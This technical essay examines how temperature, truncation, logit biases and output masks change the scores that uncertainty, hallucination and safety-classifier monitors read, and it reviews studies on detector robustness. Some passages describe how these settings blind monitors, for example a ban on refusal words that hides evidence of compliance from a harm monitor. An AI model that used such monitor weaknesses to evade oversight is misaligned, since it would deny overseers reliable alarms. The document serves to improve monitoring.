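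$$\log p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{T} - \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \sum_u p_t(u)^{1/T}.$$

The first term only rescales the old score, so on its own it would not change how answers rank. The second term depends on the number of steps and on how widely the model spread its probability at each one. At a temperature of 0.5, it adds 0.69 for a step like A and 1.57 for a step like B. Two answers with equal raw scores can therefore have very different scores after the temperature is applied.

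### What truncation removes

After truncation, a token outside the kept set $S$ has a probability of zero, and the sampler rescales the rest:

$$q(v) = \frac{p_T(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p_T(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in S.$$

Top-k chooses $S$ by number of tokens and top-p by total probability, as described in the first section. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If min-p is 0.1 and the top token has probability 0.6, the cut-off is 0.06.

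The drawn token always comes from $S$, so truncation can only raise its log-probability. The rise is $-\ln(\text{kept total})$. With top-p at 0.9, the kept total is at least 0.9, so the rise is at most 0.105 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Top-k and min-p have no such limit, because the tokens they discard can together hold most of the probability.

The table shows case B under each rule, with temperature applied before truncation. Each cell gives the number of tokens kept and the processed probability of the top token. For case A, every cell would read "2 tokens, 0.50".

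| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no truncation | 56 tokens, 0.97 | 56 tokens, 0.45 | 56 tokens, 0.11 |
| top-k, k = 50 | 50 tokens, 0.98 | 50 tokens, 0.48 | 50 tokens, 0.12 |
| top-p 0.9 | 1 token, 1.00 | 46 tokens, 0.50 | 50 tokens, 0.12 |
| min-p 0.1 | 1 token, 1.00 | 1 token, 1.00 | 56 tokens, 0.11 |

Even at a temperature of 1, the truncation rule determines which case looks more confident. A scores higher with top-k or no truncation, the two tie with top-p, and B scores much higher with min-p. Min-p raises one token's probability from 0.45 to 1, so a monitor that reads processed values cannot distinguish this step from one where the model gave the token a probability near 1 before truncation.

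Steps where only one token survives truncation are common. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens that each rule kept in long texts by ten open models. At a temperature of 1, the median for min-p at 0.1 was a single token. The processed log-probability and entropy are therefore exactly zero in at least half of the steps and give the monitor no information there. An average over the whole answer includes those zeros.

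Truncation can spoil a verdict score in a similar way. Suppose a classifier puts all its probability on its two labels, the server applies top-p at 0.9, and the monitor reads processed values. Every case with a raw score of 0.9 or more then gets a score of 1, because "unsafe" alone reaches the required total. If the temperature is also set to 0.5, every case with a raw score of 0.75 or more gets 1. These cases are tied, so no threshold can separate them. The ties fall at the top of the scale, where an operator who wants a false-positive rate of 1% would normally put the threshold.

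Setting top-k to 1 and setting the temperature to zero both make the model always choose the most probable token, but they can also produce different scores. With top-k at 1, the chosen token's processed probability is 1. The power formula also approaches 1 for the top token as $T$ falls, but software can't divide by zero, so it treats a temperature of zero as a special case. vLLM's sampler picks the top token whenever the temperature is below 0.00001 and replaces the divisor with 1. In the three-token example from the first section, the processed probability of "yes" is 0.665 at a temperature of 1, 0.99995 at 0.1, and 0.665 again at zero. An operator who lowers the temperature from 0.1 to zero to make the output more repeatable hardly changes the text at such a step, but a monitor that uses processed values would record a sharp drop in confidence.

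### Why the order of steps matters

Temperature changes which tokens some truncation rules keep. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* proves that, for every distribution and every $L$, the combined probability of the top $L$ tokens is no higher at a temperature above 1 than at 1. A top-p rule applied after such a temperature therefore keeps at least as many tokens as it would at 1. A min-p cut-off of $m$ applied after temperature $T$ keeps the tokens whose raw probability is at least $m^T$ times the top token's, so at a temperature of 2, a nominal cut-off of 0.1 is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.01 on the raw probabilities.

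Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens. A newer rule, top-nσ, keeps the tokens whose logits lie within $n$ standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature scales the standard deviation and the distances between logits by the same factor, so it doesn't change which tokens top-nσ keeps.

| Rule | Median tokens kept at T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| top-p 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| min-p 0.1 | 1 | 14 |
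| top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Roush and colleagues counted the tokens that top-p keeps when temperature is applied first. At one step of a story by Llama-3.1-8B, the top-p set grew from 4 tokens to 51,845. Gemma-4-31B was an exception. Even at a temperature of 1.5, its top-p set had a median of one token, while three other models kept between 28,000 and 143,000. The researchers suspect that a cap on Gemma's logits explains the difference, but they did not test this. The processed score can therefore cover very different amounts of the distribution in two models with the same temperature and top-p value.

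If truncation comes first, as it does by default in llama.cpp, every truncation rule chooses its tokens from the raw probabilities, and temperature only redistributes probability among them. In Case B, with min-p at 0.1 and a temperature of 2, truncating first leaves only the top token, with a probability of 1.00, while applying temperature first keeps all 56 tokens and gives the top one 0.11.

The order in which temperature and truncation are applied also affects the text. Roush and colleagues had four models write long stories at rising temperatures while a judge model rated the quality out of 10. When temperature was applied before min-p, ratings fell to between 1.1 and 1.2 at a temperature of 3. When min-p was applied first, they stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, about where they had been at a temperature of 1. Applying top-p first restored only some of the quality, because the set of tokens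 it keeps already contains many improbable ones at steps where the model is uncertain. With temperature first, the default order, coding agents using top-p at a temperature of 2 solved none of 100 software issues because their commands were garbled. If a monitor raised more alarms under those settings, the extra alarms would be justified.

### A monitor that should average zero

Some monitors try to correct for uncertainty by comparing each token with what the model expected. A natural choice is to add the entropy at each step to the log-probability of the chosen token and keep a running total:

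$$D_t = \log p_t(w_t) + H_t, \qquad M_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the token drawn at step $t$ and $H_t$ the entropy of $p_t$. A token that is less likely than the model's average choice pushes the total down, and a more likely one pushes it up. The monitor raises an alarm when the total strays too far from zero.

If the sampler draws $w_t$ from $p_t$ itself, the expected value of each term is exactly zero:

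$$\mathbb{E}[D_t] = \sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v) + H_t = -H_t + H_t = 0.$$

This holds at every step, whatever came before, so the total has no tendency to rise or fall. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The proof requires the log-probability and the entropy to come from the distribution that the sampler used. Now suppose the sampler draws from the tempered distribution $p_T$ while the monitor reads the raw one, as happens with vLLM's default log-probabilities at any temperature other than 1. The expected change per token, with the step index left out, is then

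$$\sum_v p_T(v)\log p(v) + H(p) = \sum_v \left(p_T(v) - p(v)\right)\log p(v).$$

Take a step with two tokens at 0.8 and 0.2 and a temperature of 0.5. Squaring and rescaling gives 0.941 and 0.059. The expected raw log-probability of the drawn token is

$$0.941 \times (-0.223) + 0.059 \times (-1.609) = -0.305,$$

and the raw entropy is 0.500. The total therefore rises by about 0.20 nats per token. If every step looked like this, a healthy text would reach an alarm limit of 20 nats after about 100 tokens on average. At the temperature for which the monitor was designed, the total would have a standard deviation of only about 5.5 nats by then and would rarely get that far.

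The total drifts upwards at temperatures below 1 and downwards at temperatures above 1, unless all the possible tokens are equally likely. This is because the derivative of the expected raw log-probability with respect to $\beta = 1/T$ is the variance of $\log p$ under the tempered distribution, which is never negative. In the two-token example, a temperature of 2 gives a drift of about −0.18 nats per token.

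Truncation also causes drift, which can be much larger. In case B, each step where min-p keeps only the top token adds about 2.09 nats (−0.80 + 2.89).

The simplest generation score, the average raw log-probability of the chosen token, shifts by the same amounts, because the raw entropy is the same whichever token the sampler draws. In the two-token example, the score goes from −0.50 to −0.30, so the alarm rate changes even for a monitor that reads raw values.

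An engineer can restore the zero average by taking both terms from the processed distribution, or by keeping the raw log-probability and replacing the entropy with $-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$, where $q$ is the processed distribution. The second method requires both distributions at every step. Both methods remove the drift, but the total is still not a good sign of trouble.

### The e-CUSUM study

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) explain what is wrong with it in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*. They wanted to detect when small reasoning models go wrong while the models are still writing. The models were quantized, meaning that their weights had been rounded to fewer bits to save memory, which makes reasoning errors more common. One failure they hoped to catch was the confident loop, in which a model repeats the same passage and gives every token a probability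 near 1.

In such a loop the chosen token's probability is close to 1, so its log-probability and the entropy are both close to zero, and so is their sum. If the likely token has probability 0.9999 and the only alternative has 0.0001, repeating the likely token a thousand times would change the total by less than one nat. More generally, the zero-mean proof holds for every text the model samples, good or bad, so the total tests whether the tokens came from the stated distribution and has no built-in connection to whether they are correct.

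The researchers tested this on artificial token streams, 100 for each of four patterns. The log-probability monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the confident loops. They attribute the loop detections to the monitor's total wandering randomly across the alarm limit. The false alarms probably occurred because the monitor checked that limit repeatedly during generation. The limit came from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how far such a total should stray by a given step, so each additional check added another chance of a false alarm.

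Their replacement gives each token an alarm score between 0 and 1,

$$a_t = \min(1,\; 0.7\,r_t + 0.3\,u_t),$$

where $r_t$ measures how much of the recent text consists of repeated phrases and $u_t$ flags sudden rises in entropy. It then accumulates the excess over a baseline $\mu_0$ that represents healthy text:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log(1 + \lambda(a_n - \mu_0))\right),$$

with $\lambda$ a constant between 0 and 1. An alarm follows when $S_n$ reaches a limit. The floor at zero prevents a long healthy stretch from building up credit that would hide a later problem. Statisticians call this kind of running total a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. On the artificial streams, the new monitor caught every confident loop and every stream in which rising uncertainty collapsed into a loop, with no alarms on the other two patterns.

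That perfect result deserves little weight. The researchers built the streams themselves, and the loops were verbatim repetition, which one component of the new monitor checks for. They call the test a check of the mechanism, not a benchmark. The old monitor's failures are more informative because they agree with the algebra.

The real texts came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which answered 100 school mathematics problems in a 16-bit and a 4-bit version. Ettifouri and colleagues first set the baseline at 0.15 without measuring it, but the average alarm score on healthy texts was 0.23. The total therefore tended to climb even when nothing was wrong, much like the drift from a mismatched temperature. The monitor raised an alarm on 93–95% of all texts, and its alarms were no more likely to be right than random alarms.

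They then raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile of the scores on healthy 16-bit texts, and rescored the texts written without intervention.

| Version | Recall | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 4-bit | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Since 38% of the texts were bad, the alarms now carried some information. But the false-positive rate was about 20%, four times the 5% for which the researchers had nominally set the limit. The 5% guarantee assumes that the expected alarm score of healthy text does not exceed the baseline at any step, which a percentile of pooled scores does not ensure. The guarantee also does not cover the version with a floor at zero.

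Even these results may be somewhat optimistic. They come from one model, one dataset and one random seed, and the researchers acknowledge that the texts used to set the baseline were not strictly separate from those used to test it. The loops that motivated the design were also rare. In the 4-bit version, 49% of the wrong answers reached the length limit before finishing, compared with 6% of the right ones, so the typical failure was rambling, which a repetition detector can easily miss.

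The alarm score also depends on the sampler's settings, because the monitor computes entropy from the distribution after temperature and min-p are applied. When an alarm goes off, the controller deletes some recent tokens and continues with a tighter or looser min-p. The next entropy values come from a differently truncated distribution, but the baseline stays at 0.41. The study did not measure how much this affects later alarms.

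*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026), a later study, describes a revised monitor that compared each stretch of text with reference texts at a similar position in the answer. On one set of mathematics problems, an alarm limit of 11.43 produced alarms on 3 of 62 healthy texts. For a harder set, the researchers collected new reference scores and had to raise the limit to 47.69 to get a similar rate, 14 of 299. The model and the scoring weights were the same both times. A limit can therefore need resetting when the questions change, even if the temperature and truncation stay the same.

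## How well do uncertainty detectors hold up when the temperature changes?

Cacioli's test of image classifiers changed the temperature but kept the answers fixed. A language model produces different answers when the temperature changes, and some are right where the old ones were wrong. Four recent studies tested hallucination detectors, which are meant to identify false answers, at several temperatures on question-answering tasks, and all four reported AUROC. The detectors use the token probabilities of one answer, the agreement among several sampled answers, the model's internal activations, or a combination of these.

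### One answer's probabilities

In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) score an answer by its least confident pair of neighbouring words. A word's confidence is the average probability of its tokens, a pair's confidence is the average of its two words, and the score is the negative logarithm of the lowest pair's confidence. If four words have confidences of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the pairs average 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, so the score is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The idea is that a false detail often lowers the probabilities of a few neighbouring words, a drop that an average over the whole answer would hide.

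The researchers tested the score on every combination of three models, three temperatures and three random seeds, for a total of 27 settings. In each setting, they sampled 512 answers to questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The table gives the average AUROC over the seeds.

| Model | T = 0.2 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.820 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.666 | 0.686 | 0.723 |
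| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.859 |

AUROC averaged 0.780 across all 27 settings, with a standard deviation of 0.067, but most of that spread comes from differences between the models. Within each model, AUROC rose by between 0.03 and 0.06 from the lowest temperature to the highest. At a temperature of 1.0, the standard deviation between seeds was between 0.01 and 0.02, so the rise in any one model could partly be luck, though luck is less likely to explain a rise in all three. A simpler score, the lowest token probability in the answer, also did better at 1.0 than at 0.2 for every model.

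The rise in AUROC may occur because errors become easier to detect at high temperatures, not because the score works better. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. At a temperature of 0.2, it almost never writes the wrong answer. At 1.0, it does so one time in ten, and the answer's low probability makes the error easy to detect. The errors that remain at 0.2 come mostly from questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong, and these are harder to detect. A detector's AUROC can therefore improve while users see more wrong answers.

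### Agreement among several answers

Token probabilities treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outputs, although they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning instead. The detector samples several answers to one question, often ten, and puts answers with the same meaning into one group. It then computes the entropy over the groups $C_1,\dots,C_K$:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{K} p(C_m)\log p(C_m).$$

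In the simplest version, $p(C_m)$ is the share of answers in group $m$. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Unlike the simplest version, which depends only on the text of the answers, the weighted version depends on whether the server returns raw or processed probabilities.

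Temperature affects both versions by changing how often the samples disagree. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers with raw probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Temperature | Probabilities of the two answers | Entropy | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.22 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 11% |
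| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.64 | 2% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the model will give ten identical answers to many questions, so the entropy will be zero whether the answer is right or wrong. These ties between right and wrong answers pull AUROC towards 0.5. At a very high temperature, the samples disagree even on questions that the model normally gets right. Semantic entropy should therefore rank answers best at a temperature somewhere in between.

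Hu and colleagues tested temperatures within that middle range. They drew ten samples per TriviaQA question from Llama-3.2-3B and compared four scores.

| Score | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| SelfCheckGPT (how many samples support the main answer) | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |
| Degree of uncertainty (how similar the samples are to each other) | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.870 |
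| Predictive entropy (negative average log-probability) | 0.779 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC varied by only 0.01, compared with a standard deviation of 0.003 across three seeds at a temperature of 1.0. SelfCheckGPT gained 0.03 and overtook the degree of uncertainty as the best of the four detectors. Fine-tuning the model on the quiz had a larger effect than temperature. At a temperature of 0.6, it raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.816 to between 0.852 and 0.876, depending on the fine-tuning method. These results are good evidence of stable ranking, but only for one small model, one dataset and a narrow range of temperatures.

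### Internal activations

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, tested a much wider range, from 0.1 to 2.0. Their own detector samples ten answers and takes the model's internal activations at the last token of each one, normally from the middle layer. The ten lists of numbers form a matrix. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the ten lists spread out in independent directions. The detector divides each singular value by their total to get $p_i$ and computes the effective rank:

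$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The effective rank is 1 if all ten answers have the same activations, and 10 if the activations point in ten unrelated directions with equal strength. One test question asked what became an official language of Canada in 1969, and Llama-2-7B's sampled answers were a mix of "french", "Quebec" and "constitution". Only three singular values were not close to zero (60.3, 41.6 and 24.3), which gives an effective rank of 2.82.

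Temperature acts after the model has computed its activations, so it can change this score only by changing the sampled words. If all ten samples are identical, their activations are too, and the effective rank falls to 1. The detector should therefore share semantic entropy's weakness at low temperatures.

The results for Mistral-7B, averaged over four question-answering datasets, confirm this.

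| Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.677 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore (another measure of spread in activations) | 0.646 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted | 0.674 | 0.760 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy, counting | 0.654 | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.627 |
| P(False) (the model judges its own answer) | 0.703 | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.664 |
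| Length-normalized entropy (from token probabilities) | 0.538 | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.575 |

The first four scores lost 0.10 to 0.13 when the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.1, and 0.13 to 0.15 when it rose from 1.0 to 2.0. Using activations instead of meanings did little to reduce these losses.

P(False)'s average AUROC held steady up to a temperature of 1.0, probably because the score does not depend on disagreement between samples. But the trend differed by dataset. Between 0.1 and 1.0, its AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.724 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.772 to 0.717 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. P(False) had the highest average of any score at 0.1 and 2.0, but was well behind effective rank and semantic entropy at 0.5 and 1.0. An operator who chose a detector based on results at 1.0 could easily have the wrong one for use at 0.1.

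These losses are consistent with the stability that Hu and colleagues found, because Wang and colleagues' AUROC for weighted semantic entropy also changed by only slightly more than 0.01 between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0.

### Opposite trends on different questions

In the third study of sampled answers, ranking changed even at moderate temperatures. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that need only the text and token probabilities that a commercial interface returns. One of them, Stacked, is a trained classifier that combines measures of disagreement in meaning with statistics on token probabilities across all the samples. The researchers varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 and averaged the results of three versions of the classifier.

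On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, AUROC peaked at 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 and fell to 0.461, worse than chance, at 1.2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, AUROC rose from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to a peak of 0.706 at 1.2.

The type of question may explain the difference. On HotpotQA, the share of questions for which all the samples had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, so the detector had more disagreement to measure. On AmbigQA, samples can disagree and still all be correct. One question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. More disagreement on such questions is not a sign of more errors. Consistent with this, AmbigQA's AUROC peaked at the temperature where the samples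 agreed most often.

The evidence for these trends is fairly weak. Each dataset had only about 200 questions. At the default temperature of 1.0, the 95% confidence interval for one version of Stacked ran from 0.48 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, so a rise of 0.07 could be chance. The fall of 0.24 on AmbigQA is less likely to be chance. But Stacked learns from labelled examples, and if the researchers retrained it at each temperature, as their cross-validation procedure suggests, the results compare different classifiers. A deployed classifier would keep the weights it learned at the old temperature and might do worse.

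### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different temperature ranges and different questions. The rest of the disagreement may come from which answers the researchers graded. Many detectors of this kind use the samples only to compute a score, which is then used to judge a separate main answer. A temperature sweep tests only the score if the main answer, and therefore its label, stays fixed. If the main answer changes with the temperature, the sweep also tests the detector on a different set of errors.

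Qiao and colleagues sampled new answers in every setting, so each answer needed a new label, but they did not report what share was wrong at each temperature. Hu and colleagues probably kept the main answer fixed. They left single-answer scores out of their sweep because "deterministic detectors are unaffected by temperature", which makes sense only if the model always picked the most probable token for the main answer. They do not say whether a judge model graded the answers again for the sweep, and neither do Wang and colleagues or Pawar and colleagues for theirs.

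None of the four papers describes equalizing the numbers of right and wrong answers across temperatures. Doubling the number of errors leaves AUROC roughly the same if the new errors resemble the old ones. If a higher temperature adds a different kind of error, such as the unlucky draws described above, equalizing the numbers would not help. To separate temperature's effect on the scores from its effect on the answers, researchers would need to score one fixed set of answers at every temperature, then repeat the test with new answers at each temperature.

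The share of wrong answers directly affects what fraction of a detector's alarms are correct. Suppose a detector catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. If 10% of the answers are wrong, 40% of its alarms are correct. If 30% of the answers are wrong, 72% of its alarms are correct, even though AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate have not changed.

### The missing test of a frozen threshold

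None of the four studies sets an alarm threshold at one temperature and applies it at another, so they leave the operating point untested even where AUROC is stable.

In the two-answer example, suppose a monitor counts meanings among ten samples and raises an alarm when semantic entropy exceeds 0.3, which happens whenever at least one sample disagrees with the rest. It would flag the question 45% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 89% at 1, and 98% at 2. If temperature affected every question in a similar way, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 could roughly halve the number of alarms without changing how the questions rank by entropy.

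Pawar and colleagues' figures for HotpotQA imply a shift of this kind in real data. The share of questions whose answers all had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79% over a range of temperatures in which Stacked's AUROC improved. An alarm for any disagreement in meaning would therefore have gone from flagging 11% of questions to flagging 21%. These percentages include both right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase would have been false alarms.

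Another of their detectors, Gated, has a further problem with a frozen threshold because it switches between two scores on different scales. It uses semantic entropy when the samples have more than one meaning, and a trained classifier's probability when they have only one. Suppose all ten samples for a question agree and the classifier gives it 0.6. If one sample differs at a higher temperature, the detector switches to an entropy of about 0.33, before any correction for small samples, so the score falls even though the answers now disagree. On HotpotQA, the rise in temperature would have switched at least a tenth of the questions from one scale to the other.

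*HACK* (2025), which sorts hallucinations by how certain the model was, classified more of them as certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. This is expected if lower temperatures concentrate probability on fewer answers, and it suggests that a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more errors after the temperature falls. The count does not give a false-positive rate, which requires the scores of correct answers.

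Errors made with high confidence are hard to catch even at a fixed temperature. Qiao and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct answers in RAGTruth, a collection of human-labeled answers. Among hallucinations whose average log-probability was at least that of a typical correct answer, their score caught only 9.4%, no better than flagging 10% of answers at random.

They also ran the closest published test to the missing one, but it changed the dataset instead of the temperature. They chose a threshold on one of four question-answering datasets and applied it unchanged to the other three, for four models and two ways of grading answers. Over the 96 transfers, their score averaged 69% balanced accuracy, compared with 64% for semantic entropy and 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct answers left unflagged, so it can stay the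 same when the alarm rate changes. For example, it is 70% for a monitor with 70% recall and 30% false positives, and also for one with 90% recall and 50% false positives.

Temperature may also move the operating point by changing the length of answers. In their data, the false-positive rate at 80% recall was 30% for the shortest quarter of answers and 71% for the longest quarter. A longer answer has more word pairs, so the lowest confidence among them tends to be lower. If a higher temperature makes answers longer, it could produce more false alarms even if the typical word is no less probable.

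Pawar and colleagues report recall at false-positive rates from 1% to 15%, but only at their default temperature, which was 1.0 for text. The lowest rates are also hard to measure with their data. They calculated recall separately in five parts of each dataset, so a dataset of 200 questions leaves 40 in each part. Even if all 40 answers were correct, one false alarm would give a false-positive rate of 2.5%. They conclude that operators should choose the temperature and the threshold together, which is sensible, although they did not measure how much worse a detector performs when only one is changed.

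All four studies look for factual errors, and none tests a monitor for harmful requests or answers, so their results may not carry over to safety monitors. If a model complies with a harmful request in all ten samples, semantic entropy can be zero, just as it is for ten harmless answers that agree. Temperature can also change how often the model complies. If a single token decides whether it refuses, with probability 0.8, or complies, with probability 0.2, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the rate of compliance from 20% to 6%. Because temperature would then change both the amount of harm and the score, a test of a safety monitor would have to label the answers generated at the new temperature as well as count the alarms.

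## What changes when the logits are edited?

Temperature divides every logit by the same number. A logit edit changes each token's logit by its own amount, so it can reorder the tokens within a single step. If an edit adds $\delta(v)$ to the logit of token $v$, the raw distribution $p$ becomes

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{\delta(v)}}{\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\delta(u)}}.$$

Operators edit logits to ban words, enforce an output format, reduce repetition or make answers more accurate. An edit can affect a raw score only by changing the text, but it also changes a processed score directly.

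### Biases and penalties

A logit bias of $b$ on a single token multiplies that token's odds against all the others by $e^b$:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" 0.70, so the odds of "unsafe" are 0.43. Adding a bias of 2 to the "unsafe" logit multiplies those odds by 7.39, which gives 3.17, or a probability of 0.76. An alarm threshold of 0.5 on the biased score is then equivalent to a raw threshold of 0.12, and a threshold of 0.9 is equivalent to 0.55. The ranking of inputs stays the same because the bias shifts all their log-odds equally. An operator who knows the bias can subtract it from the log-odds and recover the original score exactly.

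Generation scores are harder to correct because a bias only matters at steps where the biased token had a substantial probability. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested NoWait, which shortens a model's reasoning by adding a bias of −100 to 17 words that often begin another check, such as "wait" and "however". This effectively bans those words. If "wait" has a raw probability of 0.4 at some step, banning it divides every other token's probability by 0.6, which raises each of their log-probabilities by 0.51. Processed confidence therefore rises most at the steps where the model was most likely to start checking its work. With Qwen3-32B, the ban removed 20% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points overall and by 14 points on the mathematics competition AIME 2025.

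A ban on refusal words such as "sorry" would be riskier. It would make the model more likely to comply. Huang and colleagues' monitor predicts harm from the 50 most probable tokens at each early step, so if it read the edited logits, the ban would also remove part of its evidence about whether the model was going to refuse.

Presence and frequency penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared:

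$$z'(v) = z(v) - \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\mathbb{1}[c(v) > 0] - \lambda_{\text{freq}}\,c(v),$$

where $c(v)$ is the number of times $v$ has appeared so far. With a frequency penalty of 0.1, a common word that has appeared ten times has lost 1 from its logit. Long answers can then look less confident than short ones simply because they repeat ordinary words.

A repetition penalty $r > 1$ works by multiplication. For tokens that have already appeared, it sets

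$$z'(v) = \begin{cases} z(v)/r & \text{if } z(v) > 0, \\ r\,z(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, but it does change the effect of a repetition penalty that divides positive logits. Suppose a model assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to "yes", "no" and "maybe", and "yes" has already appeared. A penalty of 1.2 lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.665 to 0.59. A second model with logits of 12, 11 and 10 has the same raw probabilities, but the same penalty lowers the "yes" logit from 12 to 10 and its probability to 0.21. A threshold on processed scores may therefore not carry over between two models even if their raw probabilities are identical.

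### What a mask hides

A mask rescales the remaining probabilities as truncation does, but it keeps a set $A$ of permitted tokens, however improbable they are:

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\alpha} \quad \text{for } v \in A, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{u \in A} p(u).$$

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) define the feasible mass, $\alpha$, as the probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before masking.

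Operators can mask a safety classifier's output so that it always returns a valid label. The table shows two cases in which the only permitted tokens are "unsafe" and "safe".

| Raw "unsafe" | Raw "safe" | Raw probability of other tokens | Masked "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

In the second case, the classifier was very probably about to write something other than a label, such as an explanation or a reply to the user. Masking gives the same score as in the first case and removes the sign that the classifier was not answering the question. The masked score is calculated the same way as the two-label score from the first section. But a monitor that computes the two-label score from raw values can also check how much probability the labels had, which it can't recover from the processed values.

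A mask can raise or lower entropy. In the second case, if a single token holds the 0.97, entropy rises from 0.15 to 0.64. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that constrained decoding consistently lowered entropy in a system that recommends software services. The paper interprets this as a reduction in uncertainty, but a mask can lower entropy without giving the model any new information.

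*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied language models that had to judge which of two responses was better. It compared the forced verdict, which is the more probable label at the first token, with the verdict the judge reached when it could write freely. On JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical questions, three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a label on 12% to 49% of pairs. For 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the two responses reversed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the written verdict. In 827 of the 829 reversals of the forced verdict, the judge had chosen whichever response came first.

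The problem barely showed in accuracy, which differed by less than a point in seven of ten tests because the judges were close to chance on these pairs with either method. The effect depends on the model and the labels. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini started their answers with a label on at least 97% of pairs, and changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 51% to 68%. These results show that a forced label can reflect almost no judgment, but not how often this happens in a safety classifier, because the judges compared quality rather than safety.

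Masked scores can still rank answers well. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open models on five text-classification tasks. One of their scores renormalizes over the permitted tokens at every step of a label, as a mask does. Averaged over nine of the models, it separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.763, against 0.569 for agreement among ten sampled answers. Other ways of combining the token probabilities ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.754 and 0.764, but their calibration errors varied from 0.185 to 0.223.

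A monitor with access to raw values can record the feasible mass alongside its score. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of valid answers among the top five tokens and treats a result as unreliable if the sum is below 0.90. The second case in the table, with a sum of 0.03, would fail this check. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by moral values, uses a less cautious rule for missing information. If the opposite label is not among the top 20 tokens, it gives the chosen label a score of 1.0, however low that label's probability was.

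### Masks over a whole answer

A grammar mask applies the same formula at every step, with a new set of permitted tokens each time, so that the finished answer is valid code or JSON (a structured data format). Following Reddy and colleagues, the masked log-probability of a valid answer is

$$\log q(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \frac{1}{\alpha_t}.$$

Like truncation, a mask can only raise the log-probability of a valid answer. The rise is largest when the model assigned a low probability to the required format.

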